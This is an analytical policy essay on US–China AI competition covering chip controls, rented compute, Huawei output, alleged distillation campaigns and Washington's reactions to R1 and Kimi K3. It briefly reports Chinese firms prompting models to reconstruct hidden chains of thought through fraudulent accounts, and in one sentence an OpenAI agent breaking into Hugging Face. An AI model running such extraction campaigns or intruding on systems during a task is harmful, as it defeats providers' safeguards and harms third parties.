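Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally use the best Nvidia chips as long as the chips stayed abroad. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, lists several cases. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models in Southeast Asia. Tencent signed a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud company for 15,000 B200s. Together, those chips have roughly 18 times the raw computing power of the cluster that trained V3.

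Nobody knows how much US cloud compute China rents. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure is a ceiling on what could be available, not a forecast, but its size shows how little cloud companies disclose.

Alibaba and ByteDance have reportedly trained models on chips rented abroad. ChinaTalk doubted that such chips were much use for training because of the delay in sending data between countries, but this seems wrong, since nearly all the communication in a training run takes place inside the data centre. Cost and reliability are better objections to renting. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI developers explore renting Nvidia's Rubin GPU in the cloud*, insiders found rented Blackwells expensive and awkward, and rented capacity seldom comes as one large, uninterrupted block of identical chips.

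If renting really was China's largest source of compute, the November rule on remote access could matter more than any chip control since 2023, depending on whether officials refuse the licences.

### Chinese chips

Huawei made about 800,000 AI chips in 2025, and Epoch AI expects it to make 1.5 million in 2026, against 5.9 million from Nvidia. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. Its best, the Ascend 950, has about half the 8-bit speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Adjusted for performance, Huawei's expected 2026 output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million, which puts Huawei at a little under 4% of Nvidia's total.

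Huawei's AI chips still depend on foreign parts. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, its leading chip in 2025, found processors made by TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Of the 1.5 million Huawei chips expected in 2026, only about 240,000 use high-bandwidth memory made in China, and half use a slower kind of memory. Huawei sells the slower chips for processing a user's prompt, which needs less memory speed than generating the answer.

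SMIC's factories limit Huawei less than memory does. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* calculated that at most 20,000 wafers a month would be enough to make millions of Ascend processors, and conservatively put SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 by the end of 2025. So for now, the 2024 memory control is probably holding Huawei back more than the older controls on making processors. This will change as the Chinese memory maker CXMT expands. Epoch expects that by 2028 memory will limit Huawei less and the weakness of each chip will limit it more. In a very optimistic case for 2030, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, at most 18% of what Nvidia should be making in 2028.

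Software is another weakness. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips with help from Huawei's engineers, but could not complete a run and went back to Nvidia. Meituan has since claimed that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Cunningham's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* discusses whether that claim is technically plausible. If Meituan's account is accurate, training on Chinese hardware is difficult but now possible.

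### How distillation works

The other explanations concern chips. Distillation lets a lab benefit from chips that someone else paid for.

The developer of a "student" model sends questions to a stronger "teacher" and keeps the good answers. The student then trains on them one token at a time, and an algorithm reduces this quantity, called the loss:

loss = −Σ log p(teacher's next token | the question and the answer so far)

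Here p is the probability the student assigns to the token the teacher wrote. A token adds 4.6 to the loss when p is 1%, but only 0.7 if training raises p to 50%. After enough examples, the student writes much like the teacher. In the classic form of distillation, the student is also trained on the probability the teacher assigned to every other possible token, which is far more informative. Customers of an online service normally get only the text.

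A November 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University shows how little material this can take. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, reports that researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. In later papers, Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in other languages, and a team from the same university and Meituan used GPT-4o to write plans for groups of AI agents.

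Distillation works well for teaching particular skills, such as how to lay out a proof or use a software tool. It also helps prepare a model for reinforcement learning. Under the method used for R1, a model learns nothing from questions it always gets wrong, but a few thousand worked solutions from a stronger model can get it to where some of its own attempts succeed. It can then improve without the stronger model.

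A distilled model learns only from the answers its developer collected from the teacher model, so it may do badly on kinds of problem that nobody asked about. Distillation also requires a capable base model, which takes a great deal of compute to train, and the lab still needs chips to serve users. Because the teacher model has to exist first, a lab that relied on distillation alone would always be some months behind. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that overusing it could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

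This pattern fits independent tests, on which Chinese models do well at familiar tasks and worse at private, unfamiliar ones. But tuning models to public benchmarks would produce the same results without any copying.

### The September 2026 advisory

American complaints go back at least to 2024. Just Security reports that Microsoft researchers that year saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's developer service. In April 2026, the White House accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns. On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published an advisory that named six companies.

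The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* summarises the allegations:

| Company | What the agencies allege |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Organised campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok since late 2024 |
| Moonshot | Millions of exchanges with Claude and GPT since mid-2025, for the Kimi models |
| Alibaba | Distilling Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025, for Qwen |
| MiniMax | Taking chains of thought and data for reinforcement learning |
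| StepFun | Taking reasoning and coding skills in late 2025 and early 2026 |
| Z.ai | Billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026 |

The companies allegedly spread their requests over many fraudulent accounts and bought access through resellers who hide where requests come from. If one route closed, their systems switched to another. In some prompts, the companies asked a model to imagine the reasoning behind an answer it had just given, to recover the chain of thought that American companies hide.

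CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* quotes the agencies' claim that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy. The volume of requests can neither establish nor refute that claim. Ten billion tokens would be less than 0.1% of the text DeepSeek used to train V3, but a small amount of excellent data late in training can matter a lot.

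Release dates limit how much the alleged distillation can explain. CyberScoop reports that Moonshot allegedly distilled Claude Fable 5 for its Kimi models. Anthropic released Fable 5 in early June and Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July, so Fable 5 could have shaped only the last few weeks of work on K3. DeepSeek allegedly used Grok 4, among other models, but Grok 4 came out months after R1. It therefore cannot help explain R1, though it may have contributed to later models.

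The advisory also says that DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost leaves out the cost of data obtained by distillation. This is one of several costs the figure excludes, though buying answers from other models would have cost much less than developing those models.

The agencies write only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". Reuters found that, in government documents, officials encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for industry but do not tell companies to distil American models.

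Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in July, when US Commerce Department staff raised the matter at a meeting in Chengdu. They said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property but promised nothing specific. That month, China's commerce ministry also claimed that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, as CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026) reports. After the advisory, an embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development.

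Distillation is common everywhere and is not in itself illegal, as the agencies acknowledge. With some exceptions, OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using their models to build competing ones. The use of fraudulent accounts is harder to defend than distillation itself.

A US official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers replied that it is one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The second view fits the record better, because distillation cannot account for R1-Zero's gains from scoring its own attempts or for V3's efficient design, and all six companies have strong base models. Distillation probably saves them months of work on data, and a former ByteDance researcher whom Anthropic cites calls it a shortcut for that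 work.

The dispute over distillation should become easier to settle. In Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argues that distilled models may not stay as strong as American companies get better at detecting the practice. If those defences work and Chinese labs still keep pace, then the official who called distillation the main reason they have kept up was wrong.

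### What would the gap have been without controls?

Chhabra (2025), Anthropic's head of national security, argues in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, written for a Senate committee, that the important question about the controls is "where would we be in the AI competition with the CCP without them?" rather than whether they were perfect. This is the right question, but we can't observe how China would have done without the controls.

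Tech Policy Press' *Technology restrictions have become a central instrument of economic statecraft* cites reports that Chinese companies ordered more than two million H200 chips for 2026. If all of them had been delivered, they would have added over two million H100-equivalents to the 2.8 million that ChinaTalk counted, an increase of about 70%. Buyers who expect rationing often order more than they need, so real demand may have been lower.

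Even without the controls, China would have had less compute than the United States, because American companies have far larger budgets for AI. The controls therefore account for only part of the gap. But Chinese budgets are smaller partly because of the controls, since a company has little reason to set aside money for chips it cannot buy.

Epoch AI found that the share of the world's AI computing power owned by Chinese companies has fallen over time. Effective controls would produce such a decline, but the figure leaves out smuggled and rented chips, which buyers turn to when they can't buy chips legally.

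The capability gap shrank on most measures between 2024 and 2026, even as the rules got tighter. Critics take this as proof that the controls failed, but labs train models on chips they bought a year or more earlier, and many restricted chips got through anyway. Without controls, the gap might have closed completely, or it might have stayed at the same few months because Chinese labs would still have had to wait for American ideas. The public evidence does not rule out either possibility.

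The best evidence on whether the shortage is real comes from Chinese executives. In June 2026 testimony published by the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, David Feith notes that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have all publicly acknowledged compute shortages. Anthropic cites an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying controlled American chips to China "huge, really huge". Both Feith and Anthropic favour tight controls and picked quotations that help their case. Executives may also complain to win subsidies or excuse a late model. Still, a Chinese company gains little with customers or investors by admitting a shortage, and Beijing would rather its companies denied it.

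### Training models and serving users

A good lab can still train one good model during a national chip shortage, but the shortage limits how many experiments the lab can run beforehand, how large its biggest run can be, and how many people can use the result. DeepSeek's V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours to train. China's 2.8 million H100-equivalents could in theory supply that in about an hour if they were all linked together.

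Serving users creates a much larger and more permanent demand for chips. The China Internet Network Information Center estimates that more than 700 million people in China had used generative AI by June 2026. Serving them takes chips away from research, unless those chips are unsuitable for research. It therefore makes sense for Chinese companies to use H20s and Huawei chips to serve users and keep their best Nvidia chips for training.

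The controls should therefore hurt frontier training more than everyday use, and Chinese analysts expect this too. In the state-owned Global Times, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) quotes one who says that Ascend and Cambricon chips can already handle many tasks that involve running finished models. A stronger chip such as the H200 would help mainly at the frontier. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that opposes selling H200s to China, estimates that Chinese labs could use them to build supercomputers that perform about as well as the top American ones, though training would cost roughly 50% more.

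### Rhodium's two scenarios

In December 2026, the Rhodium Group modelled the effects of two American policies. It compared the computing power installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese firms, including what they rent.

In the first scenario, Trump takes a transactional approach and lets Chinese companies rent American chips through big American cloud companies. The US advantage peaks at 7 times China's compute in 2027, then falls to either 5 or 3 times by 2030. In the second scenario, the administration and Congress enforce the limits on remote access, stop smuggling and withdraw the H200 licences. The advantage doubles from 6 to 12 times in 2027 and is between 5 and 17 times by 2030.

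The wide ranges for 2030 come from a single assumption about how fast China expands its own chip production:

| US advantage in 2030 | Chinese production grows slowly | Chinese production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Transactional policy | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict enforcement leaves the United States further ahead whether Chinese production grows slowly or quickly, but the benefit is much larger if production grows slowly. If it grows quickly, years of strict enforcement would give the United States the same fivefold advantage that a transactional policy gives when production grows slowly. Controls on memory and chipmaking machines therefore matter as much by 2030 as controls on the chips themselves.

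Rhodium assumes in both scenarios that Washington closes the smuggling and unregulated rental routes, but the long delay over Megaspeed is a reason to doubt that it will. Rhodium thinks a muddle between the two policies is most likely, because White House rivalries and fear of Chinese retaliation will keep Trump from committing to either. The comparison is also slightly uneven because it counts American compute by location and Chinese compute by user, so a chip in Texas rented to a Chinese company could be counted on both sides.

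A sevenfold lead in compute does not make models seven times better, or put them any particular number of months ahead. For a rough conversion, suppose that progress depended on compute alone. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year. A rival on the same path with a fraction of the compute would then be behind by:

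months = 12 × log(compute ratio) / log(4)

A threefold compute ratio would put Chinese labs about 10 months behind, a sevenfold ratio 17 months, and a 17-fold ratio two years. Rhodium's strict scenario starts from a ratio of about six, which would put them more than 15 months behind. The measured gap is three to six months, so something other than compute is making up most of the difference.

Distillation and published research partly explain how Chinese labs have kept up. Concentration of chips may also help explain it, because frontier labs use only some of a country's chips. Much American compute serves other customers, and a Chinese lab that gets a large share of a small national total can train a competitive model. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, an earlier Rhodium study (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026), rated the United States and its allies "dominant" in chips and cloud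 computing but only level with China in AI models.

Anthropic predicts that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. By the same formula, a 12-month lead corresponds to a compute ratio of 4 and a 24-month lead to a ratio of 16, both within Rhodium's range. But the United States already has more than four times China's compute without having a 12-month lead. Anthropic's prediction therefore also depends on Washington stopping most distillation, as the company acknowledges in its proposals.

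### The case against controls, and the replies

Nvidia's most direct objection to the controls is that they cost it revenue. Jensen Huang has put the Chinese market at $50 billion a year, money that could pay for research that keeps American chips ahead. Under the 2026 arrangement for the H200, the US Treasury would also collect 25% of each sale. Nvidia does lose revenue, but probably less than $50 billion a year. Beijing limited imports of the H20 and H200 after Washington allowed them, so Nvidia could not have made all those sales. The high-bandwidth memory in its chips is also scarce worldwide, so Nvidia can use some of the memory that would have gone to China in chips for other buyers.

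Critics also argue that the controls create the competitor they are meant to prevent. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* argues that the rules bought time but pushed Chinese companies to build an independent system. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, told the Global Times that a long halt in Nvidia's H200 shipments could speed up the move to Chinese chips.

Epoch AI, which is otherwise sceptical about Huawei, describes how export controls could help the company. Nvidia's software is good partly because leading labs push it to its limits and report what breaks. If controls make Chinese labs use Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei will get the same kind of feedback, and its chips could improve faster than their specifications suggest. So far the effect is small, because Chinese labs still choose Nvidia when they can.

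Supporters of the controls reply that Beijing was already trying to replace American chips. Its Made in China 2025 plan and its national chip fund came years before the 2022 rules. Supporters also doubt that exports would slow Huawei. The Institute for Progress argues that Huawei can't make enough chips to meet Chinese demand, so an imported Nvidia chip adds to China's total instead of replacing a Huawei chip. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumes that Huawei makes 800,000 AI chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. It still projects that Huawei's computing power will fall from 5% of Nvidia's to 2%, because Nvidia grows faster.

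This reply is strong for the next two or three years but weaker for the 2030s, when Chinese memory production will have grown and Huawei could sell everything it made to customers with no other supplier. The controls' drawbacks come later than their benefits, so people who expect the decisive years of AI to come soon tend to support the controls.

Huang's remaining argument is that China has something to lose if it runs on American chips, and that tighter controls give up this leverage. But Beijing sees this too, and has restricted imports to avoid becoming dependent. Chhabra told the senators that the only "addiction" the Communist Party will accept is other countries' addiction to China. Renting chips to China would give Washington more leverage than selling them, since an American cloud company can quickly cut off a customer, while Nvidia cannot take back a chip it has sold. Chinese labs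 also know this, and might train models on rented chips while building up Huawei for everything else.

China's commerce ministry says the rule on remote access disrupts normal trade and global supply chains. Analysts in the Global Times are more candid about the rule's effects. One of them, Xiang Ligang, said the gap between the best Chinese and American models "could persist for quite some time" because large training clusters cost so much. He expects China to compete by making practical AI cheap enough for everyone to use, which needs many ordinary chips and only a few of the best.

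## How do surprise releases change policy, and when does alarm become panic?

Chinese labs have gained on American ones month by month, but Washington has mostly noticed after two releases, DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026. Both times, share prices fell and politicians demanded action before any government had published a test of the model. Such alarm can force overdue decisions, but it can also lead a government to act against a threat that nobody has measured.

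### From surprise to panic

*Generalised panic* is alarm about a rival's progress that spreads across markets, government and AI companies and drives decisions before anyone has checked the claims. It usually builds in this order:

1. A company or government announces something surprising, and almost all the available figures are its own.
2. Investors sell, because they can't afford to wait until someone checks the figures.
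3. Officials and executives cite the fall in share prices as proof that the announcement matters.
4. People who already wanted a particular law or subsidy present it as the answer.
5. Independent testers publish their findings, after some of the decisions have been made.

Citing a fall in share prices as separate evidence does the most damage, because it counts one claim twice. Investors were reacting to the same announcement as everyone else.

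A government can reasonably respond to a surprise release by reviving an old proposal if it deals with the problem that the release exposed. A good bill can wait years for enough votes, and a government that drafts its whole response in a week will probably draft it badly. If a measure was already planned and officials did not cite the release when they adopted it, the measure is poor evidence of panic, even if it came out in the same month.

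### Does the Sputnik comparison hold?

Two days after the crash, Bloomberg Government's *China’s DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* (2025) reported that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had called R1 a "Sputnik moment" for AI. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. The launch frightened Americans mainly because the same kind of rocket could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States.

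Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress told a House subcommittee in April 2025 that comparing DeepSeek to Sputnik was "technically misleading". In *Written Testimony of Tim Fist* (2025), he calls Sputnik a dramatic leap but says DeepSeek's best work matched American models that were about eight months old. Soviet engineers also built their technology themselves and kept it secret, whereas DeepSeek depended on American chips and gave its models away.

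Fist is right about R1 but overstates Sputnik's lead. The United States launched its own satellite, Explorer 1, just under four months after Sputnik, and R1 followed OpenAI's o1-preview by about the same interval. The real Soviet lead was in heavy rockets, since Sputnik weighed about 84 kilograms and Explorer 1 about 14. The better objection to the comparison is that DeepSeek reproduced something OpenAI was already selling, whereas the Soviet Union put a satellite in orbit before the United States had managed to.

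The Sputnik comparison works better as a description of Washington, where few people had taken in the public information that preceded each surprise. The US and Soviet governments had both announced in 1955 that they would launch satellites, and Moscow had announced a successful long-range missile test in August 1957. DeepSeek had published V3's design and training cost a month before the stock crash.

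### The missile gap

Sputnik proved that the Soviet Union had one powerful rocket. The alarm that followed was mostly about how many missiles it would have in a few years, and nobody in the United States could count them. The American intelligence agencies produced joint estimates of Soviet intercontinental missiles, which changed a great deal over four years:

| Date of estimate | What the agencies wrote |
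|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 10 prototypes at some point between mid-1958 and mid-1959 |
| August 1958 | Able to have 100 in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 on launchers by mid-1961 |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 launchers in mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers |

The usual count of missiles in service in September 1961 is four. The figure of 500 was therefore more than 100 times too high, and even the last estimate was at least twice the true number.

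The agencies' figure of 500 was an estimate of how many missiles Soviet industry could build if Moscow chose to. Politicians and columnists repeated such figures as forecasts. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. But Moscow chose not to build that many, because its first long-range missile was huge, expensive and slow to fuel, and its engineers were already working on better ones.

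Some of the proposed remedies also predated the alarm. The Gaither committee, a panel of outside experts, had been studying fallout shelters since the spring of 1957. It reported to President Eisenhower a month after Sputnik and called for spending tens of billions of dollars on missiles and shelters. Eisenhower resisted most of the spending, but the findings leaked, and John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign.

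American spy satellites first returned film in August 1960, and within about a year their pictures had shown that the United States was ahead of the Soviet Union in long-range missiles. By then, Washington had committed to a large missile force, and it eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, said in 1967 that the country would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans.

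The same alarm also produced useful institutions. In 1958, the government founded NASA and the defence research agency now called DARPA, which later funded the early internet. Congress passed the National Defense Education Act, which funded student loans and the teaching of science, mathematics and languages. Eisenhower brought a full-time science adviser into the White House and approved the spy satellite programme that would disprove the missile gap. These measures were worthwhile whether the Soviet Union had four missiles or 500, whereas the Minuteman force was much less worthwhile if it had only four.

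### What Washington did after R1

Within two days of the market crash, lawmakers and companies had suggested tighter export controls, more federal research money and lighter regulation of AI. President Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" and repeated an earlier promise to put tariffs on foreign chips. Tariffs were an odd response, because they would make American data centres more expensive just when a rival had found ways to spend less. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, blamed Biden's AI policies.

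Some senators reacted more cautiously than investors. According to Bloomberg Government, Democrat Mark Warner asked whether DeepSeek was "really as powerful as it says". Republican John Cornyn relayed a suggestion that China might be lying, but added that if the technology was real, American companies could build on it.

The main measures of the following six months had different origins:

| Measure | Planned earlier? | Did officials cite DeepSeek? | Did it fit what R1 revealed? |
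|---|---|---|---|
| Bans on government devices (the Navy, NASA, Texas and other states, then a House bill) | The 2022 ban on TikTok was the model | Yes | Yes for the app, which sends users' data to China |
| Senator Josh Hawley's bill to end trade and joint research in AI with China | Unclear; he introduced it two days after the crash | Yes | Poorly, since R1's weights and method were already public |
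| Licence requirement for the H20 chip, April | Yes; Biden officials had considered it | No; they cited supercomputers | Partly |
| AI Action Plan, July | Yes; Trump ordered it four days before the crash | Not in the instruction to test Chinese models | Yes on open-weight models and testing |

The device bans were sensible but narrow. They kept officials from typing government information into a Chinese company's app, which would have been a risk even if R1 had been a mediocre model. They did nothing about R1's capability, and the privacy argument does not apply when an American agency runs a copy of R1 on its own computers.

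Hawley's bill comes closest to panic. As written, it could have made downloading R1 a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison. American researchers would have lost access to a method that everyone else could read about and use.

The H20 decision is harder to classify. DeepSeek trained R1 on H800s, which Washington had already banned. But reasoning models produce very long answers, and the H20 generates text well, so R1 made the H20 more valuable to China. Officials could have made that argument in April 2025 but did not.

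Congress's own inquiries were slow to produce agreed facts. On 8 April, 11 weeks after R1's release, a House science subcommittee held a hearing on DeepSeek. Haley Stevens (2025), its senior Democrat, described R1 as "on par with some of the most advanced American AI systems", while Fist testified that DeepSeek was about eight months behind. Some of the scores supported each view, but no American agency had published a test to help members choose between them. CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models at the end of September, more than eight months after R1 came out.

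A week after the hearing, the House Select Committee on China called DeepSeek a "profound threat" to national security. According to SiliconANGLE's *China's DeepSeek labeled national security threat in bipartisan House committee report* (2025), the committee accused DeepSeek of sending American users' data to China and training its models on data taken unlawfully from American companies. The committee recommended new restrictions on exporting AI models to China. Gizmodo reports that some of the committee's evidence of distillation came from OpenAI. OpenAI was well placed to know how DeepSeek had used its service, but it also stood to gain if the government restricted a cheaper competitor.

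In the year after R1's release, the US loosened its chip controls despite the alarm in speeches. The administration dropped the AI diffusion rule in May 2025 and let Nvidia resume H20 sales to China that summer. In January 2026, its Bureau of Industry and Security opened the way for sales of the much stronger H200. If alarm over R1 had driven chip policy, the controls should have tightened. A surprise release creates pressure to act but doesn't settle what to do. People who wanted more chip sales could cite R1 as proof that the controls had failed, while others cited it as a reason to tighten them.

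### What happened after Kimi K3

Moonshot announced K3 on Thursday 16 July 2026, sooner than people who follow the field closely had expected. *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* (Gordon, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei and others had not expected a Chinese lab to come so close for another six months, and that Elon Musk had suggested early 2027.

On Friday, TSMC's shares fell 7% although it had just reported a 77% rise in quarterly operating profit, and SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, fell 9%. American shares fell less. Nvidia was down 1.2% by early afternoon, compared with 17% in the R1 crash, and MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* reports that the Nasdaq Composite fell 1.4% that day. Chip shares were already falling before K3 appeared, so the model explains only part of these losses. Z.ai lost almost 30%, the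 steepest fall Gordon lists. Z.ai is also Chinese, so its investors presumably feared losing customers to Moonshot rather than China overtaking the United States.

Some claims about K3 became stronger as they spread. Gordon wrote that Arena had ranked it the best model available, but MarketWatch reported that the ranking was for front-end code, which produces the part of a website that users see. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) reported that K3 needed far less computing power than Claude, although Moonshot had not disclosed its hardware (Fortune, 2026). The technology specialist Alvin Graylin told DW that Chinese models cost a tenth as much as frontier American models, but K3's advertised price of $15 per million output tokens was about a third of Claude Fable 5's $50. Another analyst, Patrick Moorhead, called the response an "overreaction shockingly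 similar" to the one after R1.

Within a week, Treasury Secretary Bessent said the US could impose sanctions over alleged theft of intellectual property, and Trump threatened to block American access to Chinese models. On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 and of breaking the chip controls. He claimed that the company had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and used others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models" (Stan, 2026, *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*). Nvidia's chief executive disagreed.

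China's commerce ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and also argued that companies in both countries distil models all the time, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

K3 became a new target of these complaints, but the White House had already complained about distillation in April, and the Commerce Department had issued its guidance on chip sales to Chinese companies abroad in May. If Kratsios could prove the accusation, sanctions on Moonshot would fit it, unlike blocking K3 in the United States, which would take the model away from American developers and leave Moonshot with its chips, its data and its customers in the rest of the world.

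*Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI* (2026), a commentary from late July, adds that a ban would not make American networks safer, because attackers elsewhere could still download the weights. It also notes that defenders use these models. When an OpenAI agent broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face that month, Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in its response. These are good arguments against a general ban, but they don't rule out barring Chinese models from sensitive government systems.

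The biggest improvement since R1 was in testing. UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment of K3 on 23 July, a week after Moonshot announced the model. They tested only hacking, where K3 was well behind the leading American models, and based its overall score on a single benchmark. The test could not show which chips Moonshot had used or whether it had copied Claude. Even so, Congress had an official assessment of K3's hacking risk before Moonshot was due to release the weights.

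### November 2026: a scandal instead of a release

The largest tightening of chip export controls since 2023 came on 16 November 2026, when BIS restricted renting advanced chips to Chinese companies abroad. Moonshot had published the weights of K3.1 Pro 12 days earlier, but reporters connected the rule to Nvidia. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called it the first policy response to the scandal over Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Huang had stepped down days before the rule, after reports about his ties to a businesswoman at the Singapore company Megaspeed. She reportedly helped arrange $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, and some of the chips may have gone to China (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

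The rule fits the scandal well, since Megaspeed is suspected of selling remote access, according to *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026). It also fits what Kratsios had alleged about Moonshot in July, and Thailand is one of the five countries for which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added a licence requirement. In its press statement, BIS said that advances in cloud computing had made remote access easier, and it did not mention Megaspeed or any Chinese model.

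Work on the rule began before the scandal. The House had passed a bill on remote access in January, and The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access* shows that a small group of officials was working on a rule in the summer, after K3 and before the scandal. The outlet's later article, *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*, noted that finishing the rule could help the department answer its critics. The scandal therefore probably affected the timing, and perhaps the parts that Morrison Foerster says few people had expected. K3 may have helped start the drafting, so its effect on the rule is hard to separate from the scandal's.

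The department issued the rule without the usual advance notice, a step often reserved for emergencies. But little about the underlying problem was new to the government. Commerce investigators had begun examining Megaspeed in 2024, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). The department says it acted "strictly by the book", and no charges are public. The change by November was that the public knew about the case and Congress was asking questions.

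A diversion scandal moved chip policy further than either model did, perhaps because politicians could ask a named official why a particular company still had its chips. When a release surprises them, they can instead blame China, the previous administration or the state of American science.

### Was either case a panic?

Investors panicked over R1 and sold on claims they had misread. Within a month, Nvidia had regained most of its lost value. In Washington, the early speeches and Hawley's bill also fit the definition of panic. But most of the measures that took effect were older plans or modest precautions, and chip controls loosened. Most politicians used R1 to argue for things they already wanted, which wastes an opportunity but does less harm than a rushed law.

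Markets reacted more mildly to K3, but the White House reacted more sharply. The threats of bans and sanctions came before the official test, which is how a panic starts. Developers were still using Chinese models heavily through OpenRouter in September, so the threat to block those models had not yet had much effect.

Some specialists think the greater danger is complacency. Akin Gump's *House Science Convenes Hearing on DeepSeek* (2025) records that witnesses warned Congress not to dismiss Chinese progress as imitation. Gregory Allen, in *DeepSeek: A Deep Dive*, told the same hearing that Huawei's chip progress showed a growing Chinese edge. Zoe Lofgren (2025), the science committee's senior Democrat, said its members had understood in the previous Congress that American leadership was under threat and had written several bipartisan bills in response. On this view, the alarm over R1 was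 justified but a year or two late.

The record since then supports much of this. Chinese models got closer on most measures, and K3 arrived sooner than Amodei and Musk had expected. The worst lapse in the controls caused no public alarm when it began, and no new model or market crash drew attention to it. For a year from May 2025, exporters were unsure whether Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries needed licences. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, said Chinese companies had been buying Nvidia's Blackwell chips through this gap, "very likely at scale", according to a Reuters report in Hong Kong's The Standard.

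Alarm about Chinese progress was reasonable, but model releases were a poor guide to when Washington should act. Labs train models on chips they already have, so by the time a model surprises anyone, the decision on chip exports that would have mattered most is long past.

### Testing models before they make headlines

Fist proposed a permanent government team to assess foreign models and chips "before they become headline events". He noted that DeepSeek's research had been public and that Huawei had similarly surprised Washington in 2023 with a phone containing an advanced chip made by SMIC. The government had no analysis of its own when R1 came out, so it relied on DeepSeek's for its first reaction.

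The team would use published papers, code and other clues to predict what unreleased models could do, and would interpret the specifications of Chinese chips. It would also combine secret intelligence with information from American labs, forecast risks in hacking and biology, and advise on the technical limits in export controls. Fist thinks the team needs people who have built frontier models, most of whom are young and work outside government. He told the subcommittee that the median federal scientist or engineer is over 45, while the median age on the Manhattan Project was 25. He suggested putting the team in NIST, the standards agency that includes CAISI, because NIST can hire flexibly and pays fairly well.

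Forecasts of this kind would probably have softened both shocks. Anyone who had read the V3 report in December 2024 knew that DeepSeek had a strong, cheap base model, and OpenAI had already shown what reasoning training could add to one. K3's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index was only one to two months ahead of the trend in Chinese models. A public forecast with a range of dates would have made K3 look like an early result in a known trend. Forecasts can also be badly wrong, as the missile estimates were, so the team would need to publish its uncertainty and correct its figures quickly.

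CAISI already does part of this work, but in the summer of 2026 it was poorly equipped to do more. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, complained in an August letter to Commerce Secretary Lutnick that the centre had no permanent head. The administration had removed Collin Burns, an AI researcher, four days after he took over in April. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, the same week CAISI was testing K3.

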